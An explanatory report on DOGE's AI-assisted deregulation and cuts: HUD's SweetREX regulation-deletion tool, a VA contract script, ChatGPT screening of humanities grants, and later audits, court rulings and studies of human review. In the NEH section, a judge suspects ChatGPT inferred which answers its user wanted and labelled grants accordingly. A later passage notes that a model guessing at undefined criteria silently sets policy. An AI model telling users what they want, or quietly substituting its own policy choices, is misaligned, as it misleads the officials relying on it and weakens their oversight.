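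DOGE planned to start training agency staff in July. Each agency would need less than four weeks to produce its list, due by September 1. DOGE would then "roll-up a delete list of 50% of all Federal Regulations", according to a slide quoted in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. That left less than five months to propose the repeals, deal with public comments and finish.

At DOGE's estimate of 2.4 hours per section, the work would have taken 240,000 hours, enough to occupy about 300 people full time from September 1 to January 20. The legal timeline was a bigger obstacle than staffing, since the federal government could have found 300 people. Repeals usually take effect 30 days after publication, so agencies would have had to publish them by about December 21 to meet the January 20 deadline, and complete a White House review and a comment period before that. The full process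 typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025).

### The two trials

DOGE staff offered two case studies as proof that the tool worked. They wrote that at HUD it had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. The Post confirmed through three HUD employees and internal documents that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulations. But a HUD spokesperson said that the department had not completed any decisions on using AI to cut regulations and that the process was "far from final." The 1,083 "decisions" were probably recommendations that employees had looked at, with the legal work of repeal still to come.

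The other claim was that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders. The CFPB did not answer the Post's questions, and the Post could not confirm that the bureau had used AI at all. Later articles that repeat the claim rely on the same slides. The claim also doesn't include the number of deregulations, so 100 percent could mean only a few.

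DOGE staff kept promoting the tool after the story came out. According to a WIRED excerpt in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, Christopher Sweet helped lead an August call that introduced SweetREX to federal workers, and he said the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini models.

### Misread statutes

The only public account of the tool's mistakes comes from one HUD employee who took part in the review. The employee told the Post that the tool flagged several places where HUD's drafters had supposedly misunderstood the law, and that some of these flags were wrong. In a couple of places, the tool had "read the language wrong" and flagged correct wording as going beyond the statute.

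This is a serious kind of mistake, because the tool's main purpose was to compare regulations with their statutes. The employee's account isn't enough to establish how often it happened, since the employee may have seen only part of the spreadsheet and could report only errors that somebody noticed. If there were only two errors in 1,083 sections, that would be an excellent record for any reviewer. Human review evidently worked in these cases, because a person who knew the statute caught the problem. Nobody has reported what happened to sections whose reviewers were less sure of the law.

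The evidence about the VA script is much better because ProPublica could check the script's prompts and output against real contracts. For SweetREX, HUD has released a few sample rows in its guides for reviewers, but not the prompts or full results. The employee did not name a regulation or statute in the published account, so an outside lawyer cannot check whether the employee or the model read the law correctly.

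### Would an AI-assisted repeal survive in court?

DOGE staff told agencies that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court," according to slides HUD released. The July presentation also listed four "DOGE lawyers" who had "vetted and endorsed" the tool. One was James Burnham, who had left his job as DOGE's general counsel in June and later joined Musk's AI company, xAI (Bravender, 2025, *Ex-DOGE attorney joins Musk AI firm*).

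Burnham's argument was more modest than the slides'. He told the Post that DOGE had looked for every legal and technological way to repeal as many rules as possible within Trump's term, and that AI was "one logical strategy to make significant progress in that finite amount of time." He did not claim that a judge would give weight to a model's findings. He later wrote that agencies would still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after using AI, as quoted in Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*.

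The flags would probably not protect a repeal in court. If HUD repealed a rule because it believed the statute had never authorized the rule, a judge following *Loper Bright* would not defer to that belief, whether it came from a lawyer or from Gemini. Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If HUD's only reason for a repeal was a misreading of the statute, like those the HUD employee described, it generally could not defend the repeal with a new reason during the lawsuit.

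An agency must also explain why repealing a rule makes sense, even if no statute requires the rule. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because the agency had not adequately explained it. No statute specifically required airbags at the time, so SweetREX might well have recommended deleting that rule too under its main test.

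The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is considering repealing a rule that bars lenders from tying loan officers' pay to a loan's interest rate or other terms. Silver, who worked at the bureau for more than 12 years and helped write the rule, discusses the possible repeal in *AI for Federal Rulemaking*. The statute behind the rule is far stricter, and according to Silver it would apply automatically once the rule was gone, so repeal could leave lenders worse off. Seven lawyers and economists worked nearly full time for over a year to write the rule. Silver thinks a much smaller team could repeal it, but doubts that anyone could do so in 36 hours, DOGE's estimate for the work without AI.

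Silver supports some uses of AI in rulemaking. The CFPB received over 1.4 million comments on a 2017 payday lending rule and needed many contractors to process them, a job Silver would gladly have given to software. Silver's doubts are about using AI to decide what to repeal and why. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, made a similar distinction at a July 2025 event that Government Executive covered. "When it comes to reasoning, we can't outsource it," she said, and she called having a "human in the loop" far too weak a safeguard for some tasks. Dan Berkovitz, a former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, expected opponents of a rule to ask in court who had shaped the model. The former Labor Department employee who doubted that a model could apply *Loper Bright* had a narrower concern, which was whether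 it could get the law right.

Ascher and Lewis, who work at the legal policy group Governing for Impact, make the most developed case against AI-written repeals. Courts have long required agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that relies on a language model should likewise have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and how it tested the results. That requirement would be a problem for HUD, which has refused to release SweetREX's prompts. They also argue that an agency could breach its duty to consider public comments if it simply accepted a model's badly skewed summary of them.

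The paper calls this analysis provisional, and some parts are stronger than others. It suggests, for example, that a model prompted to favor repeal might have an illegally closed mind, but acknowledges that no one is known to have met that standard, even against a human official. It also criticizes DOGE for allowing only 12 minutes to review a proposed repeal. On HUD's slides, the 12 minutes are for public comments, and lawyers get another 30 minutes to work on the proposal, which is still very little time for a contested rule.

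The best reply is that judges seldom investigate how officials arrived at an idea. Suppose a model flags a section, and a HUD lawyer reads the statute, agrees that the section serves no purpose, writes an explanation and answers the comments. A court would mostly review that explanation, and it might not matter that the idea came from a model. The same reply weakens the objection in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that the government cannot audit how a commercial model was trained, since it could not audit everything that influenced a human official either.

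But a lawyer who does all this has spent much of the time that SweetREX was supposed to save. A 93 percent saving depends on people accepting most of the software's output, which would also make a repeal easiest to attack. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which liked the idea of using AI to search for outdated rules, also worried about this. It pointed out that an agency usually has to rely on the reasoning it published, unlike a judge, who can correct an opinion that contains an AI error.

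Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law expert at the University of Michigan, told the Post that Trump's "flashy sideshow efforts to avoid the legal strictures" generally "don't stick", and that companies are uncomfortable ignoring a rule that the government repealed illegally. He was talking about Trump's unilateral repeals, such as an order on showerheads, rather than SweetREX. His point applies to SweetREX only if agencies used it to skip legally required steps. Companies might then keep complying with the old rules, and the promised savings would not appear.

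### The missed target

Agencies deleted far fewer than 100,000 regulations. The White House budget office credited them with 646 deregulatory actions in the administration's first eight months, but only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026). The other 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal materials. Most of the 218 removed text that no longer had any effect. The Agriculture Department, for instance, took credit for cutting rules for tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

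One action can delete many sections, so 218 and 100,000 are not directly comparable. But the 218 actions would have had to delete about 460 sections each to reach DOGE's goal. The count stops about four months before the January deadline, but a late rush of repeals is very unlikely. Ascher and Lewis noted that the "avalanche" of repeals that DOGE expected agencies to send to the White House in the fall had "yet to materialize." Agencies have to publish repeals, with reasons, in the Federal Register, but it shrank from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the administration announced a plan to eliminate 702 rules in July 2026, half a year after the deadline, which also suggests that half the code had not already gone.

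The administration did issue fewer new rules, which doesn't require a tool for finding old ones to delete. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, though 2024 was unusually busy because outgoing administrations hurry to finish their rules.

Several things probably held the plan back. People involved told the Post that agency employees had often rebuffed DOGE's attempts to take a larger part in deregulation because they did not want to hand over their decisions and doubted that DOGE understood technical rules. DOGE's staff cuts also got in the way. One of these people said the White House wanted their agency "higher on the leader board" but the agency lacked the staff and time to write the repeal notices. SweetREX was supposed to automate that writing, but by late July it had evidently not solved the problem at that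 agency. A record-long government shutdown then took up part of the fall, and DOGE closed before the deadline.

### Looking for a repeal that came from the tool

Nobody has publicly traced a repealed regulation to SweetREX. The records HUD released do not show whether it wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, a source familiar with them told FedScoop, and the source said the Federal Register would not show this either. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had used the tool. No US law requires an agency to disclose that AI helped to write or repeal a rule, according to a July 2026 WIRED article republished by Fast Feed. A Notice & Comment essay on how the law would treat an AI-assisted repeal at HUD uses a hypothetical example.

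SweetREX is also missing from HUD's inventory of its AI uses. The simplest explanation is that HUD never used the tool regularly. But the DOGE team could also have run it without HUD counting it as its own, or HUD could have left it out by mistake. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the tool had no effect.

The titles of some withheld documents suggest that work continued for longer than the public record shows. One of Langmack's files is called "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx" and is apparently from November 10, 2025, more than two months after agencies were supposed to finish their lists. Another title refers to a directory of prompts and a template for a "DFR" (direct final rule). Someone was apparently preparing to draft repeals with AI, but the title is not evidence that HUD published any.

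The clearest sign that AI contributed to repeals comes from the VA and involves guidance documents rather than regulations. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* reports that the VA released records confirming it used AI to identify guidance to repeal for not fitting the administration's agenda. The VA has not said which tool it used, and nothing published so far links that tool to SweetREX. Agencies can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, so software could have had more influence on guidance than on regulations, and outsiders would have had less chance to notice.

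### The records lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about SweetREX from official documents comes from Democracy Forward's records requests. The group sued HUD and the State Department on June 27, 2025, after the agencies produced none of the records it had been requesting since March. The requests covered HUD's use of AI to propose repeals, and the use of AI to monitor student visa holders and assess federal workers. HUD's guides and slides became public the following spring.

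Democracy Forward brought a second suit, against HUD, the White House budget office, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. In their formal answer of January 30, 2026 (OPM, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2026), the agencies denied every allegation they did not specifically admit. Such answers are routine and reveal little about the tool.

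The main dispute now is over the documents that HUD withheld, including its AI prompts. Records law lets agencies withhold internal deliberations so that employees can give frank advice before a decision. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that this protection does not cover exchanges with AI, because "computers are not entitled to candor." Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought that working through a problem over several prompts could count as deliberation, though he said it was good practice for agencies to disclose that they had used AI.

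Davisson's argument seems stronger for SweetREX's standard prompts, which the program applies to every section of a department's regulations. That makes them closer to a policy than an employee's exchange with a chatbot, which may resemble thinking aloud. Harper adds in *The Classifieds* that the protection is optional, so HUD could release the documents even if the law allows it to withhold them. HUD had not released them as of mid-2026, and Democracy Forward was still waiting for a meaningful response to most of its AI requests across the government.

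Some of the people and ideas behind the plan have moved to other parts of the government. Langmack now lists his job as executive director of "deregulation AI" at the White House budget office. The Transportation Department has planned to use Gemini to draft rules in minutes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is using AI for a more limited task, analyzing public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

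## What audits and court records showed in 2026

Officials examined the VA's contract cuts more closely than SweetREX because two senators asked them to. On June 13, 2025, a week after ProPublica described the munchable script, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, wrote to the VA's inspector general. Their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025), included an analysis by Democratic committee staff and detailed questions about AI.

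### What the senators asked

The staff had searched federal contracting databases for VA contracts terminated for convenience between January 20 and May 30, and found more than 650. The senators wrote that a majority seemed to be for direct services to veterans or for critical operations. They counted more than 150 contracts for quality of care, medical oversight and preparing hospitals for accreditation, and more than 110 for construction and infrastructure, such as boiler maintenance. They also counted over two dozen for medical supplies and equipment, more than 15 for nursing home care, four for cancer and tumor registries, and one for converting a veteran's van.

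Those counts add up to a little over 300, just under half of the total. The claim that most of the contracts were critical therefore depends on categories for which the senators gave no number, such as prosthetics and carrying out the PACT Act, and on what counts as critical. A hospital needs a working boiler, but the VA could argue that its own staff should be able to prepare for an accreditation visit. Agencies also routinely end contracts for convenience, so some of the 650 cancellations were probably unrelated to DOGE.

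The senators wrote that DOGE and VA officials had used algorithms "to make or inform" cancellation decisions, which slightly overstated the evidence. Their questions were more careful. They asked for the recipient and purpose of every terminated contract that Lavingia had identified. They also asked what his formal assignment was, whether his instructions included using AI, how the VA approved his code, how it protected personal information, and whether any of this broke a law or policy.

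A dated list of the terminated contracts that Lavingia had flagged would have settled much of the argument about his influence. The question about approval was also worth asking, given how quickly he had written the program.

### The inspector general's count

The inspector general published *Review of Contracts Terminated for Convenience* (report No. 25-03033-230, according to Targeted News Service) on September 22, 2026. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 2,210 contract actions and found that the VA had terminated 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, for convenience. The VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them for convenience. Some of the 435 were single orders under a larger contract, so fewer than 435 whole contracts ended.

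The VA seems to have ended less than it announced in March 2025, when it said it would cancel 585 contracts worth about $1.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the VA may have counted contracts in March, while the auditors counted actions. The Senate staff's count of more than 650 probably included some routine terminations and some contracts that the VA later restored. By July 2025, Fahrenthold and colleagues had found at least 35 contracts that DOGE's website still listed as canceled after the VA had revived them.

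The $1.1 billion is what the terminated contracts were worth, not the amount saved, since the VA may already have spent part of it.

Settling 267 of the terminated contracts cost the government about $10.6 million, according to Bureaucracy Times, a blog that gives a detailed account of the review. Of these settlements, 150 cost nothing and the other 117 averaged roughly $90,000 each. If all 267 are among the 435 contracts, another 168 had no settlement agreement, so the final cost could be higher.

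### How the VA's lists went wrong

On May 16, 2025, the VA gave Congress a list of more than 445 contracts that it described as "terminated and closed." Their stated values totaled $120.8 billion, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (Oliverio gives $120.9 billion). That was almost twice the value of all the VA's contracts. Over a sixth of the total came from the $74 million action that the VA had listed at more than $21 billion.

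The list's errors were not only financial. It included 80 contracts that had ended between 2021 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Lawmakers also found contracts on the list that were not marked as canceled in the government's official procurement database, according to House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*.

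The inspector general traced these values to the VA. A dashboard the department had built to track terminations miscalculated contract values, and the officials who compiled the lists for Congress "were unfamiliar with contracting and acquisition terminology," according to the review, as quoted by Bureaucracy Times. Lavingia's script, which wrongly valued contracts at $34 million, is also unlikely to be the source because the total would have been only about $15 billion even if all 445 contracts had carried that value. The VA reported eight times as much.

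In July 2025 the VA sent Congress a longer list, of 1,667 contracts that it said it had terminated or was terminating. The auditors found that 366 of them had been terminated, 17 of which the VA later reinstated. The other 1,300 or so were mostly supply orders that had reached their normal end, including those for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps, along with more than 150 orders for health care services such as nursing homes. An official in the VA's Category Management Support Office told the auditors that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended."

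Fahrenthold and colleagues had already reported in July 2025 that more than three quarters of the contracts on the VA's latest list had no money left to save. This was probably the list the auditors examined, since their figures imply that 78 percent of its entries were not terminations. The reporters had also checked 103 cancellations that the VA sent to DOGE around May, and at least 45 looked misleading. Contracting data showed no termination for 34 of them. In another case, the VA reported a contract as terminated after its holder, an 85-year-old hospital chaplain in Denver, had died, and DOGE claimed $98,700 in savings.

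Only about one in five entries on the July list was a termination, so matching that list against Lavingia's could greatly overstate the script's influence.

The inspector general's figures also suggest roughly how many contracts officials spared. If everything on the July list was among the 2,210 actions, then removing the 1,300 or so that were never terminations leaves fewer than 500 that the VA either restored or kept after considering them, about as many as it ended. The auditors said only that some of the 1,775 might have been candidates that officials decided to keep.

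### Silence on AI and on harm

The account in Bureaucracy Times contains no finding about AI, Lavingia or his script. The auditors may still have looked into the senators' questions. But they probably didn't report how many terminated contracts came from Lavingia's list, because anyone writing about the review would have been likely to mention that number.

That account also lacks the independent assessment of harm to veterans that the senators had requested. Officials said the terminations had "no negative impact," according to Mordowanec. The VA had made much the same claim since March 2025, before it had finished deciding what to cancel. Testing the claim would require visiting hospitals that lost a service and finding out whether employees took over the work, another company did it, or nobody did.

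The inspector general made no recommendations, and the VA's purchasing leaders agreed with the draft report without comment. They had sent Congress a corrected list on April 13, 2026, three months after the auditors briefed them on the problems, but the auditors did not check the new list either. In a statement listed by Targeted News Service, Blumenthal called the cancellations "reckless." His criticism is compatible with the auditors' finding that contracting officers generally followed the rules despite at least 47 orders, because the officers handled the paperwork but did not give the orders.

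### DOGE's savings claims

GAO found similar problems across the government in its audit of DOGE's savings, published in August 2026. DOGE claimed $110 billion in savings from almost 30,000 contracts, grants and leases on its website, the "Wall of Receipts". It had not calculated most of the contract savings by the method described on the site. GAO did not have enough information to verify the method for 96 percent of the grant savings, and DOGE never answered GAO's questions. The VA's $1.1 billion in actual terminations would be less than 2 percent of the $61 billion that DOGE claimed from contracts alone, even if all of it were savings.

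One of the largest entries was $1.7 billion for a Defense Department contract that provides computer services to more than 700 military clinics and hospitals. Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) reports that DOGE proposed ending the contract but agreed after a discussion to take no action. The auditors found that nobody had terminated the contract, cut its scope or withdrawn any of its money, but the claim stayed on the website.

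GAO checked savings, so its findings have little bearing on how staff chose what to cut. But they show that an entry on DOGE's website is poor evidence that a cancellation took place, and even weaker evidence that a model recommended it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best evidence of how DOGE staff used a language model comes from a lawsuit about a different agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In early April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. Their lawyers questioned two DOGE staff members, Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox, under oath in January 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs. The American Historical Association (2026), another plaintiff,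 has published the transcript of Fox's testimony. The judge rejected the government's attempt to stop the spread of videos of the depositions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Viral DOGE Deposition Videos Can Remain Online, Judge Rules* (2026).

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* described how the two men had worked. NEH employees had already rated grants made since January 2021 by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects in the president's orders. Fox made his own spreadsheet by searching grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "equality" and "gay," and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants." He then turned to the grants that NEH employees had marked as not applicable and used ChatGPT to find reasons to put more of them "on the road to termination."

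Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the NEH spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and keep the whole answer, including an explanation, under 120 characters. He appears to have done this for about 1,160 grants, based on the range of spreadsheet cells that McMahon cites. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

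ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation mentioned the industry's influence on waste management and ended with "#DEI." It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the writings offered insight into Jewish thought. It gave the same answer for a plan to digitize books with movable flaps, citing "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts."

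McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests which answers Fox wanted. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone may explain many of these answers. Almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity if the phrase is read loosely, and Fox had given the model no reason to read it strictly. The plastics answer is harder to explain that way. Someone could test the effect of the wording by running the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, then comparing the answers. McMahon does not describe such a test or say how often ChatGPT answered no.

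Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the resulting lists but was not told that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue wherever the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects." Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent out the termination notices himself. McDonald testified that he had not typed his own signature on them, so presumably DOGE did.

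It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers changed the outcome. About 1,477 grants were put on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" on the day they first met. Another NEH official testified that the two men later made clear they wanted to end any grant that did not fit the administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. McDonald's email suggests that DOGE was canceling grants even where the stated reason supported keeping them. Many grants might therefore have been canceled even if ChatGPT had answered "no." McMahon did find that DOGE used the ChatGPT reasons, along with keywords and the date of the award, to select grants. But because so few grants survived, the reasons may have served mainly to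 justify a decision that Fox and Cavanaugh had largely made already.

The testimony also contradicted a March 31 email in which Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top." Cavanaugh admitted under oath that neither the White House nor its budget office had applied such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to make McDonald move faster.

The government's first official record of the NEH decision consisted of 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI or explained who had chosen the grants or how. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. An agency's failure to mention AI is therefore weak evidence that it didn't use AI, unless someone has forced it to search its files. This matters for the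 VA case because no comparable testimony from the VA officials who received Lavingia's list has become public.

McMahon ruled that the mass termination violated the grantees' free speech and equal protection rights, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out. She found that the government could not shift responsibility to ChatGPT, which she called its "chosen instrument," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. She ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

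A VA contractor would have trouble using most of this ruling. The court found a free speech violation because the government punished grantees for the views in their projects, and maintaining ceiling lifts doesn't involve expressing a view. The finding about DOGE's authority comes closer to applying, since DOGE representatives helped order the VA terminations in February 2025. But VA contracting officers with the legal power to end contracts carried out those orders, while at the NEH a DOGE employee sent the termination letters himself.

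## How "eliminate waste" became a sorting rule, and what human review could catch

At the humanities endowment, Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE staff members behind the grant cuts, turned the president's policy into a single yes-or-no question for ChatGPT. At the VA and HUD, turning a presidential order into a question a model could answer took several steps, and at nearly every step someone replaced a hard judgment with an easier one. Most of the steps look reasonable on their own, but the final rules had little to do with waste or illegality.

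### From waste to the opening pages

Waste usually means paying more for something than it is worth. To find it, a reviewer has to know what a contract costs, what the VA gets for the money and what would happen without it. Trump's contract order did not define waste, and it also told agencies to redirect spending toward the administration's policies. A contract could therefore be a candidate for cancellation because it was bad value or because the administration did not want it. POGO objects that some officials call any spending they disagree with "fraud." Lavingia told PBS News, in an interview POGO quotes, that "we didn't find any examples of fraud" at the VA.

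The VA's leaders chose the first substitute for "waste" in March, when they said they were canceling "non-mission-critical or duplicative" contracts. Price was not part of that test, so a bargain on something less important could be canceled while an overpriced contract for something critical was kept.

Lavingia's main test was how far a contract was from patient care. The levels in his prompt look much like the questions in the VA's questionnaire, and he may have borrowed them, though nobody has reported that he did. The questions were sensible, but the VA had written them for staff who knew the hospital, and Lavingia gave his version to a model that had only the document to work from. When someone at DOGE complained that the results were not aggressive enough, he added more categories to cancel.

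Lavingia's 10,000-character limit then meant the test was whether a contract's opening pages mentioned patient care. That depended partly on where a contracting officer had put the description of the work.

The working rule for the unreadable ceiling-lift contract, which nobody seems to have chosen, was to cancel anything that did not show a link to patient care in its first few pages.

### From unlawful rules to undefended ones

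The regulation order was more specific, targeting rules that were unlawful or did more harm than good. DOGE's instructions to reviewers, among the records that HUD released, instead called for removing provisions that might be overreach or "impose unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress has legislated." That phrase covers two kinds of rules that go beyond the words of a statute: those that unlawfully exceed the agency's powers, and those that fill in details Congress left to the agency, which is what most regulations are for.

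DOGE staff then reduced the goal to a spreadsheet column headed "Statutorily Required." The column did not distinguish rules that Congress never authorized from rules that it authorized but did not require, and it left out costs and benefits. Deciding whether a statute required a section still took interpretation. In the guide's example of a section that the model found to be required, the visible part of the model's reason cites a statute "authorizing" something. If the model counted that permission as a requirement, it used a more lenient test than the column heading stated, and reviewers could not tell from the label alone which test it had used.

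DOGE staff changed the rule again by making deletion the default. A section would now be deleted unless the model found a requirement for it or an employee defended it.

In both cases, the question changed to fit the text the program had. A contract rarely states what a service is worth, and a statute rarely states what a regulation costs, so a program that reads only one or the other has to answer a different question. People do this without AI too. The VA's February list apparently went directly from the goal of cutting waste to selecting contracts by industry code.

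### What a better model would fix

Some of the errors came from a weak model or missing text. The blank ceiling-lift file and the 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million are the clearest cases. A 2026 model could read a whole contract and its modifications, look up the current value in USAspending, and report any file it couldn't read.

Much of this was possible in 2025 without a better model. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) builds the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which searches legal codes for every provision that fits a description. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) tested STARA on finding federal crimes, adding its components one at a time and using the same language model throughout. When STARA had little more than the raw text of each provision, only 58 percent of the provisions it flagged were crimes. Detailed criteria and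 examples raised that to 76 percent, and adding the neighboring text needed to make sense of each fragment raised it to 96 percent. The researchers checked 50 results per version, so the figures are rough, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

Other errors came from undefined or disputed criteria. A careful reader can usually tell from a statute's text whether it creates a crime, but reading a contract won't settle how many layers removed from a patient is too many, or whether the VA should exempt psychosocial support from cuts.

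A better model given a criterion like that can guess, apply the words literally, or ask. A good guess might save a useful service that a literal reading would cancel, as with the office internet contracts. But a model that guesses is setting policy, perhaps without any official noticing, and its guesses could change when the VA bought a new version. Asking is the most useful response. Before labeling anything, a strong model could point out that Lavingia's prompt called for canceling healthcare technology management but protecting the maintenance of critical equipment, and ask which instruction should take priority, though someone with authority would still have to decide.

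Better models could help resolve the many disputes that are about facts. Whether VA employees can take over an inspection, for example, depends on vacancies, qualifications and workloads. An AI agent with access to personnel records could check those for thousands of contracts, probably better than an official in Washington could, and this would considerably reduce the second group of errors. But officials would still have to decide how much extra the VA should pay to keep work in-house, and how many useful contracts it is willing to lose for each wasteful one it catches. A model can estimate the consequences of each choice, but no public record shows that DOGE or the VA ever made one.

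Better information changed some decisions at the VA, where leaders restored services in February and March after specialists explained what the contracts were for. A model that had read the ceiling-lift contract would probably have spared it, even with the same people in charge and the same goal. The humanities grants support the opposite argument, that a more capable model solves nothing because people who want cuts will get them from any tool. Few of those grants survived, whatever ChatGPT answered.

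Nobody can say how the errors divide between the two kinds, because nobody has published a checked sample of the labels.

For regulations, the closest test of capability is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states' unemployment insurance laws contain particular provisions. These questions are similar in form to SweetREX's main question. STARA was right 83 percent of the time when judged against a survey that Labor Department lawyers spend six months compiling. The paper also found that the lawyers had missed many provisions, and correcting for these omissions raised the figure to 92 percent. The remaining mistakes included confusing related legal concepts and misreading exceptions, which resembles the HUD employee's complaint that SweetREX "read the language wrong."

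Two commercial tools did much worse. Westlaw's scored 58 percent and Lexis+ AI scored 64 percent, though Westlaw's accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025), an earlier study using the same questions, found general models helpful for preliminary research but far short of what their promoters promised for simplifying regulation from start to finish. Current models would probably beat all these scores. But even an 8 percent error rate across the 200,000 sections that DOGE counted would mean 16,000 wrong answers, including rules wrongly kept and rules wrongly deleted.

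### How well people check AI advice

Lavingia, the VA and DOGE's staff at HUD all responded to worries about mistakes by saying that people would review the output. Several recent experiments tested how well people do this, but none involved canceling contracts or repealing rules, so they are only a rough guide.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a trial with 66 law students. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases and decided whether each met seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone. Others saw an AI recommendation for each requirement, with quotations from the case file. The students with AI were 6.0 percent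 more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided.

The quotations probably mattered a great deal, because a student could use them to check the AI's report against the file in seconds. Neither DOGE tool could offer this check where it was most needed, because a quotation can show that a contract supports patient care or that a statute requires a rule, but not that no such evidence exists. To check a "no" from SweetREX, the answer that led to deletion, a reviewer would have had to search the statutes.

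Worledge and colleagues also looked at how the Los Angeles court handled these cases without AI. Staff there spend about four minutes on each case, and defendants respond to only 6 percent of the debt suits. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough to block a judgment. Human reviewers with little time and nobody arguing the other side had let those six through.

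Time pressure also matters when the reviewers are experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. For half of the images, they had ten seconds each. The AI estimates reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7 percent, an expert who had correctly placed a sample above or below a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side after seeing a bad AI estimate. Good estimates corrected a wrong judgment only 29 times.

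The time limit did not make those harmful switches more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their estimates in these cases ended up further from the truth. Some of the 38 might have changed their minds anyway, since people don't always give the same answer twice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is a reason to send a flagged contract to the person who knows it best.

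The evidence closest to DOGE's deletion default comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure labeled as AI-generated, and asked whether the figure was correct. Some workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This small extra task made them less likely to reject both wrong and correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

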